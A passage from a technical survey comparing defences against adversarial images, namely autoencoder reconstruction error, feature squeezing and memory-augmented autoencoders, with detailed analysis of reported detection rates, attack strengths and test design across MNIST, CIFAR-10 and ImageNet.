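Training the autoencoder on the classifier's predictions instead of pixels helps very little on the easy data sets but a great deal on CIFAR-10 with the stronger classifier. The paper's explanation, that perturbations survive in the pixel-trained autoencoder's output, may not be quite right. With ResNet-56, that autoencoder gave an accuracy between 16.1% and 16.6% against every attack, from the subtle Carlini-Wagner to FGSM with changes of 0.3. If surviving perturbations caused the errors, accuracy should vary with the attack. The more likely cause is that the autoencoder compresses each image to 40 numbers, and its blurred copies lack the detail ResNet-56 needs.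 Training on predictions still helps because it keeps the detail that matters to the classifier.

The method detected Carlini-Wagner attacks with an AUC of 0.999 on MNIST, about 0.98 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.930 on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-56. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.888 against SLIDE, an attack that limits the sum of all pixel changes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested what they present as this method and obtained an AUC of 0.502 against the same Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. Their version kept the pixel error in the training loss and added the error in the class scores. It also appears to use the pixel reconstruction error as its detection score, whereas the original compares predictions. Because the two detectors differ, the lower AUC is not evidence against matching predictions.

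The score also responds to problems that no attacker caused. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added blur, noise or changes in brightness, the average score was about three to six times as high when the corruption turned a correct prediction into a wrong one as when it did not. An operator may find these warnings useful, but a flagged image is not necessarily an attack. Seldon's *Adversarial AE detection and correction on CIFAR-10* documents an open-source implementation.

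### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still uses MagNet as a baseline, usually against smaller perturbations than those in its own FGSM tests. *KoALA* (2025) limits the change in each pixel value to 2/255, or 0.008, less than a third of the smallest FGSM change that Meng and Chen used on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10, MagNet's detection rate was low against PGD and unstable across attacks. The rate in *KoALA* covers only images that the detector accepted before the attack. It leaves out normal images that the detector wrongly rejected, so it needs to be read alongside the detector's accuracy on normal images.

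*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) also moves from pixels to hidden layers, with a detector that measures reconstruction errors across the classifier's layers and needs no adversarial examples for training. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, LNG, a detector that does learn from adversarial examples, had an AUC of 0.914 against PGD when its training included that attack and 0.631 when it did not. The detector that Wójcik's group trained on adversarial examples scored high, but it may also do much worse against an attack it has not seen.

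Researchers have also applied autoencoders to vision-language models, which process images together with text. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses autoencoders that describe an input with a small number of active features. It uses adversarial examples from one attack to find the features that respond to attacks, and its tests include images from a different data set or a different attack. The detection threshold targets a false positive rate of 2% on clean images. Because half of the test images are adversarial, precision, the share of flagged images that are adversarial, is much higher than it would be in use. A detector that catches 90% of attacks at a 2% false positive rate would have a precision of 98% on such a test set, but only about 4% if one image in a thousand were adversarial.

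## Feature squeezing tested on standard image sets

Feature squeezing, like MagNet's divergence detectors, compares the classifier's predictions on two versions of an image, but it makes the second version with fixed filters instead of a trained autoencoder. Xu and colleagues start from the idea that digital images carry more detail than a classifier needs and that attackers exploit the extra detail. A squeezer turns many slightly different images into the same simplified one, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs. The method doesn't require training a network, but the classifier has to run on the original image and on every simplified copy.

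### Three ways to simplify an image

The first squeezer reduces the colour depth by rounding each pixel value to one of a few levels. For a depth of $i$ bits, a value $x$ between 0 and 1 becomes

$$x_{\mathrm{squeezed}}=\frac{\mathrm{round}\big((2^i-1)\,x\big)}{2^i-1}.$$

At 4 bits there are 16 levels, about 0.067 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.60 to 0.62, rounding returns it to 0.60, but a change from 0.63 to 0.64 moves the rounded value from 0.60 to 0.67. Rounding can therefore enlarge a change, a risk that Aldahdooh and colleagues mention for squeezers in general.

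Rounding works best on MNIST, where a depth of 1 bit turns every pixel black or white with a cut at 0.5. A change of 0.30 can't push a pixel across that cut if its value was below 0.20 or above 0.80, as most are in the digit images. Colour photographs have pixel values throughout the scale. If the values are spread evenly between the 16 levels, a change of 0.012 moves about 18% of them to the next level, by 0.067 each, so the average change is still 0.012. Rounding a photograph therefore scatters the perturbation more than it removes it, but this can still defeat an attack that depends on a precise pattern across many pixels.

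Median smoothing slides a small window over the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. A 2-by-2 window has two middle values, and Xu and colleagues take the larger. If the window contains 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and a pixel that an attacker has set to 1.0, the result is 0.3. The mean would be 0.425, which still contains part of the attacker's change. Wiyatno and colleagues note in their review that median filtering worked better than mean or Gaussian smoothing.

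Non-local smoothing searches a larger area around each small patch, for instance 13 by 13 pixels, for similar patches and replaces the patch's centre with their average. This tends to cancel random noise and preserves edges. Xu and colleagues did not use it on MNIST because similar patches are hard to find in the digits.

The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 classifier after each squeezer. The Carlini-Wagner attacks target the next class in order.

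| Squeezer | Normal images | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | Carlini-Wagner L2 | Carlini-Wagner L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.84% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Colour depth, 5 bits | 94.55% | 17% | 12% | 40% | 0% |
| Colour depth, 4 bits | 93.11% | 21% | 69% | 84% | 7% |
| Median, 2 by 2 | 89.29% | 38% | 84% | 87% | 88% |
| Non-local smoothing | 91.18% | 27% | 80% | 84% | 11% |

Reducing the colour depth barely helps against the L0 attack, which changes a few pixels drastically. A pixel that has moved from 0.1 to 0.8 rounds to a level near 0.8, so the change remains. Median smoothing discards such a pixel because its neighbours outnumber it. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that colour reduction removes small changes to many pixels and smoothing removes large changes to a few.

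Smoothing also fails when the attacker changes too many pixels in one window. Two bright pixels are enough to make the result of a 2-by-2 window bright, whereas a 3-by-3 window tolerates four. This may be why the larger window did better on MNIST, where the L0 attack changes about 5% of the pixels. It restored the correct label for 67% of the images aimed at the next class, compared with 39% for the smaller window. Colour reduction can also work against L0 attacks. On ImageNet, a depth of 4 bits restored the correct label for 38% of the L0 images aimed at the next class and 67% of those aimed at the class the model rated least likely. Rounding leaves the attacker's few pixels in place on ImageNet too, so it probably helps by disturbing the rest of the picture.

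### From two predictions to a score

Feature squeezing scores an image by the L1 distance between the class probabilities for the original and those for the squeezed copy, which is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\sum_i \big|\,g(x)_i-g(x_{\mathrm{squeezed}})_i\,\big|.$$

Here $g(x)_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The score is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 2 when each assigns probability 1 to a different class. An operator can't know which attack to expect, so Xu and colleagues apply several squeezers and keep the highest score.

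Suppose a classifier sorts images into cats, dogs and frogs. It receives a normal picture of a cat and an adversarial one, which it classifies as a dog. The probabilities below are invented and listed in the order cat, dog, frog.

| Version of the image | Normal cat | Score | Adversarial cat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | | 0.05, 0.92, 0.03 | |
| Reduced colour depth | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.24 |
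| Median smoothing | 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 1.64 |
| Non-local smoothing | 0.86, 0.10, 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.74 |

The normal image has a final score of 0.20 and the adversarial one 1.64. Only median smoothing restored the cat label, but because the final score is the maximum across squeezers, one successful squeezer is enough to raise it. Taking the maximum also raises the scores of normal images, since it uses whichever squeezer changes the prediction most.

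With false alarms limited to 5% of normal training images, the thresholds differ widely: 0.0029 on MNIST, 1.14 on CIFAR-10 and 1.21 on ImageNet. Squeezing a handwritten digit hardly affects the prediction, so even a slight disagreement is suspicious. Smoothing a small colour photograph often disrupts the classifier's prediction, as the drop in accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29% indicates, so the threshold has to be higher. At a threshold of 1.14, the detector flags an image only if squeezing moves at least 57% of the probability from some classes to others. Reducing CIFAR-10 images to a colour depth of 1 bit disrupts so many normal predictions that the threshold would have to be 1.9997, at which the detector catches only 1.3% of attacks.

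The joint detector applies one threshold to all its squeezers. On CIFAR-10 it combines a colour depth of 5 bits with median and non-local smoothing. The joint threshold is 1.14, but colour reduction alone would need only 0.33, so it rarely affects the result. The combination detected 84.5% of attacks, compared with 83.6% for median smoothing alone. Xu and colleagues expect separate thresholds to work better but did not test them.

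### What the average detection rates hide

The tests covered eleven attacks. FGSM, iterated FGSM and DeepFool were untargeted. The three Carlini-Wagner attacks and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels one at a time, each ran twice, once aimed at the next class and once at the least likely class. DeepFool produced unrecognisable digits on MNIST, leaving ten attacks there, and JSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet, leaving nine.

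Each attack started from the same 100 correctly classified images. Xu and colleagues added an equal number of normal images, set the threshold on a random half of the combined set, and measured the rates on the other half. The rates below include only successful attacks. Where two figures are given, the first is for attacks aimed at the next class and the second for attacks aimed at the least likely class. With about 50 images per attack, one image changes a rate by about two percentage points.

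| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| Iterated FGSM | 97.9% | 55.0% | 64.4% |
| DeepFool | not tested | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 100%, 100% | 98.1%, 100% | 97.9%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 91.5%, 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 91.1%, 93.8% | 98.1%, 100% | 98.2%, 100% |
| JSMA | 100%, 100% | 83.7%, 88.5% | not tested |
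| All successful attacks | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On the two colour sets, the detector caught over 90% of the images from each Carlini-Wagner attack but missed most FGSM images. Its average is still fairly high because six of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, and six of the nine on ImageNet, are versions of Carlini-Wagner. If each of the seven attack methods counted equally, the CIFAR-10 average would be about 77%. On an equal mix of FGSM and L2 Carlini-Wagner images, the same detector would score 60%.

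The choice of squeezers may also have inflated the average detection rates. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples, but Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of squeezers and reported the one with the best detection results across all the attacks. If they compared the combinations on the held-out images, the reported rates are somewhat too high.

An earlier test used a single squeezer and only the strongest attacks. In *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) applied 2-by-2 median smoothing to six adversarial versions of each of 1,000 images, one targeted and one untargeted for each of the three Carlini-Wagner attacks. They report that, on a mix of 6,000 normal and 6,000 adversarial images, the detector was 98.80% accurate for MNIST and 87.50% accurate for CIFAR-10. On MNIST it caught 99.3% of adversarial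 images at a false positive rate of 1.73%. On CIFAR-10 it caught 95.27% but also flagged 20.27% of normal images.

Xu and colleagues attribute the false alarms to their CIFAR-10 classifier, which labelled only 78.3% of normal images correctly and gave unstable predictions on many of them. The later tests support this. With a 94.84% accurate classifier, the same squeezer detected at least 97.9% of images from every Carlini-Wagner attack, at a threshold meant to flag at most 5% of normal images. The detector therefore depends on the quality of the classifier it protects. The early test also chose its threshold to maximise accuracy on images that included adversarial examples, which an operator facing unknown attacks could not do.

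### Why a cruder attack gets through

The Carlini-Wagner attack changes an image as little as it can, so a slight disturbance may be enough to restore the correct label. Xu and colleagues observe in their early note that this minimal change is part of what makes such a simple defence effective. FGSM does not minimise its change, which on CIFAR-10 has three times the L2 size of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack's. Enough of the FGSM change may survive squeezing for the classifier to make the same mistake again, and two matching wrong predictions give a score near zero.

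FGSM changes MNIST pixels by as much as 0.302, but it fails for two reasons. The black-and-white filter reverses most of that change, which raises the classifier's accuracy on FGSM images from 54% to 92%, and the threshold of 0.0029 catches even small disagreements. However, the 100% detection rate is based on few images, because FGSM fooled the classifier on only 46 of the 100 starting images and only about half of those were in the held-out part.

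Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and iterated FGSM escape detection because their perturbations are larger, and they call for further research. Their measurements fit this explanation for FGSM but not for iterated FGSM. On CIFAR-10, iterated FGSM changed pixels by at most 0.008, with an L2 size of 0.368. The L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack made larger changes by both measures (0.012 and 0.446), yet the detector caught 98.1% of its images and only 55% of those from iterated FGSM. A change's size relative to what is needed to cause a misclassification may matter more than its absolute size. Iterated FGSM keeps raising the loss for a set number of steps, so it may go well past the point where the label first changes.

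The choice of target probably doesn't explain the difference in results between the attacks, even though iterated FGSM accepts any wrong class and the Carlini-Wagner attacks in these tests aimed at a particular one. In the early note, median smoothing restored the correct label for 67.2% of targeted and 68.2% of untargeted L2 Carlini-Wagner images on CIFAR-10.

Aldahdooh and colleagues independently tested a fixed detector against several attacks at varying strengths. They used nearly the same squeezers and set the threshold on half of each test set, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. On CIFAR-10, the detection rate for PGD fell from 73.6% at an L2 limit of 0.25 to 67.1% at 0.31 and 45.4% at 0.5. When PGD could change every pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, the rate was 8.2%, and at 16 levels it was 0.2%. Over the same range, the rate for iterated FGSM fell from 8.7% to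 0.3%. Because these comparisons hold the method of attack constant, they are better evidence that overshooting defeats the squeezers than a comparison between FGSM and Carlini-Wagner is.

Detection rates for one-step FGSM did not follow the trend: they were 29.3% at 8 levels, 35.3% at 16 and 32.8% at 32. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so a larger step adds noise without necessarily making the misclassification more robust. PGD can use a larger perturbation limit to push the image deeper into the wrong class.

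The detector can also miss images that barely cross the border between two classes. Suppose the classifier gives the wrong class and the correct class a probability of almost 0.5 each. Even if squeezing makes the classifier completely certain of the correct class, only half of the probability moves, and the score is about 1. That is below the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues used, so their detector would miss the attack even though squeezing had completely undone it. They avoided this case by tuning their attacks for high confidence. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner attack with its confidence set to zero and detected 56.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.1% and 100% in the original tests. Low confidence may explain part of the gap, although the classifier and the type of target also differed.

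Aldahdooh and colleagues reported average detection rates of 94.6% on MNIST, 43.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.6% on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. They call these results consistent with the original ones. MNIST is the easiest set in both tests, but their CIFAR-10 average is about half the original 84.5%. Ten of their 18 attack settings on CIFAR-10 were versions of PGD or iterated FGSM, and only three were versions of Carlini-Wagner.

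The contrast between FGSM and Carlini-Wagner persists in recent work. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) used feature squeezing as a baseline on CIFAR-10 and measured its accuracy on normal and adversarial images together. It reached 86.0% against Carlini-Wagner and 60.9% against FGSM, where guessing on an even mix would give 50%. Its accuracy against PGD was 74.4%, which is hard to reconcile with its near-total failure against the strongest PGD settings in the 2021 test. Feature squeezing doesn't fail against every iterated attack, and researchers need to state the attack strength they tested.

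### Compared with reconstruction error

Larger changes to an image are easier to detect by reconstruction error but can be harder to detect by feature squeezing, because they can make a wrong prediction stable enough to survive squeezing. When Aldahdooh and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, MagNet's reconstruction-error detectors caught 0.7% of FGSM images with changes of 8 levels and 100% of those with changes of 32 levels. Feature squeezing caught about 30% of both. MagNet's false positive rate was 0.77%, against about 5% for feature squeezing, so the figures for the weaker attack overstate the difference between the methods.

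Xu and colleagues compared the methods more fairly, at equal false positive rates. On MNIST, at a rate of 0.40%, MagNet's detectors caught 95.61% of successful attacks and feature squeezing caught 78.75%. On CIFAR-10, at 1.28%, feature squeezing caught 61.88% and MagNet 50.46%. The stricter threshold lowered feature squeezing's detection rate on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### What the authors claimed about adaptive attackers

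All the detection rates above come from static attacks. Xu and colleagues do not examine adaptive attackers in their early note, saying only that adapting to the detector "appears to be non-trivial". They also warn that the success of a simple defence does not rule out an effective attack.

The later paper advises against using a squeezer alone, without comparing predictions, and describes how an attacker could exploit the black-and-white filter. The attacker sets every pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, making an image that looks plain grey to a person but that the filter turns into any black-and-white picture the attacker wants. Xu and colleagues say their detector would easily catch this trick because it also checks the prediction on the unfiltered image.

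They claim that the detector makes attacks much harder, but not impossible, for an attacker who knows all of it. They tested one adaptive attack, only on MNIST, and proposed choosing the squeezers' settings at random so that an attacker can't predict them. They didn't test an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where static detection was already weaker, because they had no version of the non-local filter that the attack could use. They conclude that feature squeezing is "not immune to adversarial adaptation".

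## Autoencoders with a memory of normal images

A detector based on reconstruction error fails if the autoencoder reconstructs abnormal inputs as well as normal ones. This can happen because training minimizes the error on normal images but doesn't constrain it on others. Zhang and colleagues blamed this problem for their pixel autoencoder's poor results on CIFAR-10. A memory module is meant to prevent it by limiting what can reach the decoder.

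### Rebuilding too well

In the earlier two-pixel example, the autoencoder that stores the average brightness would also rebuild (1, 1) perfectly, even if no training image were brighter than 0.6.

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder has this fault. Such a network projects its input onto $d$ directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$. The directions have length one and are at right angles, so $V^\top V$ is the identity matrix. An input $a$, written as a row of numbers, comes out as $\hat{a}=aVV^\top$. If $a=cV^\top$ for any list of $d$ numbers $c$, then

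$$\hat{a}=cV^\top V V^\top=cV^\top=a .$$

The reconstruction error is zero however large $c$ is, so an input can be arbitrarily far from all normal data and still be reconstructed perfectly. For networks with non-linear layers, Bouman and Heskes prove this failure only for a simple data set, but they also found it in experiments on tabular data and real images. They call such inputs adversarial because an attacker could look for them. Unlike the adversarial examples in image tests, these inputs are far from any normal input.

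An autoencoder can also rebuild anomalies well because they share parts with normal images. An autoencoder trained on the digit 5 learns strokes and curves that also occur in a 9. Other researchers have suggested that the network learns to copy its input. A short enough code should prevent this, but Bouman and Heskes found that autoencoders with short codes could still rebuild anomalies well.

### How the memory module works

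*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduces the memory-augmented autoencoder, or MemAE, which has a table of learned vectors $m_1,\dots,m_N$ between the encoder and the decoder. The encoder's code $z$ serves only as a query for looking up these vectors. The decoder receives a mixture of them instead of $z$ itself, which it would receive in an ordinary autoencoder.

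The module first measures how similar the query is to each stored vector, using the cosine of the angle between them:

$$d(z,m_i)=\frac{z\,m_i^\top}{\|z\|\,\|m_i\|}.$$

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Their lengths don't matter. A softmax function then turns the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big(d(z,m_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(d(z,m_j)\big)}.$$

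Next, the module sets every weight at or below a limit $\lambda$ to zero and rescales the others so that they again add up to 1. Gong and colleagues recommend a limit between $1/N$ and $3/N$. With $\hat{w}_i$ for the final weights, the decoder receives

$$\hat{z}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{w}_i\,m_i .$$

Much of the selection among stored vectors comes from removing the small weights. Because the similarities lie between −1 and 1, no softmax weight can be more than about 7.4 times another. With 100 stored vectors, even a perfect match gets a weight of at most 7%, so without this removal the decoder would receive a blend of all 100. Gong and colleagues worry that such a blend could still rebuild an anomaly well.

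The encoder, the decoder and the stored vectors learn together from normal data, by minimising the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\hat{w}_i\log\hat{w}_i .$$

The second term is the entropy of the weights. It is zero when one stored vector has all the weight and 4.6 when 100 vectors share it equally, so minimising it favours mixtures of fewer vectors. Gong and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0002 in all their experiments. They also replaced the abrupt cut at $\lambda$ with a continuous formula, since gradient descent can't easily handle a jump. After training, the table stays fixed.

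### A case with three stored vectors

Suppose codes have three numbers and the third is always zero for normal images. The memory holds the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the limit $\lambda$ is 1/3. An abnormal image produces the query (0.9, 0.3, 0.5).

| Stored vector | Similarity to the query | Softmax weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
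| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0 |

The decoder receives half of the first vector plus half of the second, which is (0.9, 0.3, 0). The abnormal 0.5 is gone because every stored vector has a zero in the third position. The normal query (0.9, 0.3, 0) gets the same final weights and returns unchanged. If the decoder turns codes into images faithfully, the normal image has no reconstruction error, while the abnormal one differs from its rebuilt copy by whatever the 0.5 contributed.

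The memory also handles inputs that lie far out in a normal direction. The query (9, 3, 0) points the same way as (0.9, 0.3, 0), so it gets the same weights, and the output is ten times smaller than the query. A linear autoencoder could have reproduced the query unchanged. Since the memory's weights are positive and add up to 1, its output always lies among the stored vectors.

A query that moves from one normal pattern to another still passes through the memory unchanged. The code (0.4, 0.8, 0) is further from (0.9, 0.3, 0) than the abnormal query was, but the memory reproduces it exactly from the second and third vectors. If those vectors came from a different class of image, the table as a whole does not protect against the change.

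### Results on anomalies

Gong and colleagues built ten tests from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. In each test, they trained on images of one class and treated images of the other nine as anomalies. They also used three sets of surveillance video, in which the anomalies include vehicles on footpaths and people fighting. The table gives the AUC for an ordinary autoencoder, one with a memory but without the two steps that make the weights sparse, and the full design. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages over the ten classes.

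| Data | No memory | Memory, weights not sparse | Full MemAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.962 | 0.973 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.571 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| UCSD-Ped2 video | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.941 |
| CUHK Avenue video | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.833 |
| ShanghaiTech video | 0.697 | 0.688 | 0.712 |

The full design improves on the ordinary autoencoder every time, by 0.013 to 0.038. When Gong and colleagues trained both networks on the digit 5 and gave them a 9, the ordinary autoencoder rebuilt the 9, while MemAE produced a 5 of similar shape, as intended.

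Some of MemAE's gain may come from sparsity rather than from the stored patterns. On UCSD-Ped2, an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty that keeps most of its code near zero reached an AUC of 0.929, achieving about half of the improvement. MemAE's AUC fell to 0.932 without the removal of small weights and to 0.937 without the entropy term, so each contributes a little.

These anomalies are different things in front of the camera, not adversarial examples chosen by an attacker to deceive a classifier. On CIFAR-10, MemAE barely did better than chance at telling one class of photograph from the nine others, even though the classes differ from each other much more than an attacked image differs from the original.

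A memory may stop the autoencoder from copying a perturbation into its output. But as calculated earlier, even removing all of a Carlini-Wagner perturbation barely raises the reconstruction error, and raises it even less if the memory makes the reconstruction less exact. A memory should help more against strong FGSM noise. Gong and colleagues did not test either attack.

### Memory Defense

*Memory Defense* (Adhikarla, Luo and Davison, 2022) is designed for adversarial images and divides the stored vectors among the classes. With 100 vectors and ten classes, each class gets ten vectors. A ResNet-50 classifier, the "memory selector", first predicts the class of the input. The memory module computes the weights much as MemAE does, then masks the vectors outside the predicted class so that the decoder can't use them. A second, much smaller classifier labels the rebuilt image.

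In the example with three vectors, suppose the first two belong to coats and the third to shirts. If the selector predicts a coat, the decoder can't use the third vector, so a code that has drifted towards shirts is still decoded as a coat. This works only if the selector chooses the right class, so Adhikarla and colleagues trained the selector on PGD adversarial examples as well as normal images. They trained the autoencoder and the small classifier on normal images only.

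The training loss also includes a term that rewards bad reconstructions from the wrong classes' vectors, but its effect is probably small. Adhikarla and colleagues pass the wrong-class error through a function that stays between 0.5 and 1 for positive inputs, then multiply the result by 0.0001, so the term can change the loss by at most 0.00005.

They report classification accuracy on the rebuilt images, which is a test of purification in the terms used for earlier methods. They expected adversarial images to have higher reconstruction errors, but they give no detection rate or false positive rate and leave adding detection to future work.

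The tests used Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the first three attacks, the table shows accuracy at the largest change tested, which was 25 brightness levels on Fashion-MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Adhikarla and colleagues give two results for each L2 Carlini-Wagner test, and the table shows the lower one.

| Data and system | Normal images | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
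| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary ResNet-50 | 93.66% | 62.52% | 56.10% | 59.08% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST, selector alone | 92.36% | 87.55% | 78.62% | 81.04% | 76.35% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Memory Defense | 92.36% | 90.03% | 89.99% | 89.80% | 88.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNet-50 | 92.78% | 70.40% | 51.49% | 53.39% | 45% |
| CIFAR-10, selector alone | 92.00% | 81.20% | 59.73% | 63.67% | 48.31% |
| CIFAR-10, Memory Defense | 92.01% | 86.93% | 86.94% | 85.01% | 88.33% |

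On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary ResNet-50 still labelled 62.52% of FGSM images correctly, so Memory Defense's 90% accuracy is not the share of successful attacks it stopped. The ResNet-50 got about 37 in every hundred images wrong and Memory Defense got about 10 wrong, a net improvement of 27 images in a hundred.

The attacks also seem weak. The L2 Carlini-Wagner attack reduced Meng and Chen's undefended CIFAR-10 classifier to zero accuracy, but here it left an ordinary ResNet-50 at 45%. Adhikarla and colleagues ran it with five rounds of binary search and 1,000 steps, where Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds and 10,000 steps. In the iterated FGSM attack, each step moved a pixel by up to 0.05, more than the total change allowed in the two weaker CIFAR-10 tests (2 and 8 levels, or 0.008 and 0.031). A single step reached the limit in those tests, so the attack had little room for the fine corrections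 that distinguish it from plain FGSM.

The accuracy of Memory Defense hardly varies with the strength of the attack. On CIFAR-10, FGSM with changes of 2 levels lowered accuracy from 92.01% to 86.95%. A change of 16 levels lowered it to 86.93%, and in a separate comparison a change of 0.3, or about 77 levels, lowered it to 86.64%. Noise nearly forty times stronger should destroy more of the information a classifier needs and so reduce accuracy further. One possible explanation is that the hard choice of a class hides the gradients the attack needs.

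Adhikarla and colleagues claim a significant improvement over two earlier defences, PixelDefend and ComDefend. They took the figures for both from the original papers instead of running the defences themselves, so the classifiers and attacks may differ.

### How much the memory contributes

To separate the parts of the system, Adhikarla and colleagues tested them on Fashion-MNIST with FGSM changes of 25 levels.

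| System | Normal images | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 87.62% | 53.64% |
| Small classifier with an autoencoder, no memory | 89.70% | 68.69% |
| Memory selector alone | 92.36% | 87.55% |
| Full Memory Defense | 92.36% | 90.03% |

In the reported numbers, the plain autoencoder raises accuracy by 2 points on normal images and 15 points under attack, but the accompanying text states that it reduces accuracy slightly on normal images and greatly under attack. *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings* (2020) also found that a simple autoencoder improves classification under attack.

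Going from the plain autoencoder to the full system raises accuracy under FGSM by another 21 points, but that step adds both the memory and the selector, a large classifier trained on adversarial examples. The selector alone accounts for most of the gain, since adding the masked autoencoder and the small classifier to it raises accuracy by only 2.5 points. Adhikarla and colleagues don't report a clean test of the memory, which would either keep the selector and compare the system with and without stored vectors, or use a selector trained only on normal images.

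For normal images, the small classifier scores 87.62% on the originals but 92.36% on the rebuilt versions, exactly the selector's score. This suggests that the rebuilt images reflect the selector's decision. If the decoder can use only coat vectors, it tends to draw a coat, and the small classifier then gives the same label as the selector.

This makes the results under attack harder to explain. Against iterated FGSM on CIFAR-10, the selector alone was wrong on 40% of images, but the full system, which depends on the selector to choose the vectors, was wrong on 13%. Adhikarla and colleagues say the final stage is meant to correct the selector's mistakes, and vectors of the wrong class may preserve enough of the image for it to do so. The attacks on the selector and on the full system may also have produced different images, which would mean the two error rates are not directly comparable.

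In an outside test, *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published defences and asked them to write attacks. The most successful agent lowered the accuracy of one version of Memory Defense from 93.0% without an attack to 88.1%. No agent lowered a second version's accuracy below 92.1%. The same set of agents cut MagNet's accuracy from 71.1% to 0.1%.

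Memory Defense held up, but this is only weak evidence that it is robust. The best agent broke 11 of the 51 defences, where breaking a defence meant reducing its accuracy to less than half of its normal value. The agent computed usable gradients for only 22 of the 51, so it often failed before the attack began. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run simplified versions of some defences or chosen poor settings.

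Other recent work uses "memory" in different senses. In *MemLoss* (2025), it means adversarial examples saved from earlier training rounds and reused to make the classifier itself more robust. *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks* (2026) belongs to research on Hopfield networks, an older design that stores patterns and recovers them from damaged copies. Researchers have also used a memory of normal images to protect a steering model.

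### Memory size, lost detail and rare images

The number of stored vectors has to suit the data. If there are too few, they can't represent the variety of normal images, and the reconstruction errors of those images rise. Gong and colleagues used 100 vectors for MNIST, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for video. In the video model, each vector has 256 numbers and describes a small area of the clip, so the table contains 512,000 numbers. On UCSD-Ped2, the AUC varied little with the size of the table once it was large enough.

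How much computing time the memory adds depends on the rest of the network. Adhikarla and colleagues measured 0.0017 seconds for their autoencoder without the memory and 0.0062 seconds with it. Gong and colleagues report that the memory adds 0.0004 seconds per video frame, on top of about 0.026 seconds. Their two timings appear to be swapped, since the model with the memory has the shorter one, but the difference is small either way.

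Loss of detail is a more serious problem for a detector. Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit how well an autoencoder reconstructs anomalies far from the normal data, but say that it severely reduces the autoencoder's ability to reconstruct anything and makes training considerably more complex. A mixture of a few stored patterns can't reproduce every fold in a coat or every background. The missing detail increases the reconstruction error of normal images, so the detection threshold has to be higher. In purification, the second classifier has to classify images that lack this detail.

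The autoencoder is likely to reconstruct rare but normal images worst, because training lowers the average error over all images. Suppose that 1% of the training images show snow and that one more stored vector would cut their error from 9 to 4. The average would fall by 0.05. If the same vector could lower the error of half the images by 0.2, the average would fall by 0.1, so training would use it for the common images. The autoencoder would then have to rebuild the snow scenes from patterns of dry weather.

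The overall false positive rate can hide a high error rate on rare normal images. In a test set of 1,000 normal images that includes ten snow scenes, a threshold that allows 5% false positives could reject all ten snow scenes and 40 other images. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Adhikarla and colleagues report errors on rare normal images separately.

A memory learns what is common, whether or not it is harmless. In one of the data sets Gong and colleagues used, about 80% of the network traffic records are labelled as attacks. Following earlier work, they treated the attacks as normal, so the memory stored attack patterns and the detector flagged ordinary traffic as anomalous.

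## Tests with AdvGAN and with filtered, rotated or warped images

Rotating a photograph or applying a photo filter can change almost every pixel and still leave a natural-looking picture. These changes add no fine noise for a squeezer to remove, and they may not make the image harder for an autoencoder to rebuild. AdvGAN adds a perturbation, but it trains its generator to make the result look real. Researchers have tested detectors much less often against these attacks than against FGSM and Carlini-Wagner, so some of what follows is prediction based on how the detectors work.

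### Three meanings of "input transformation"

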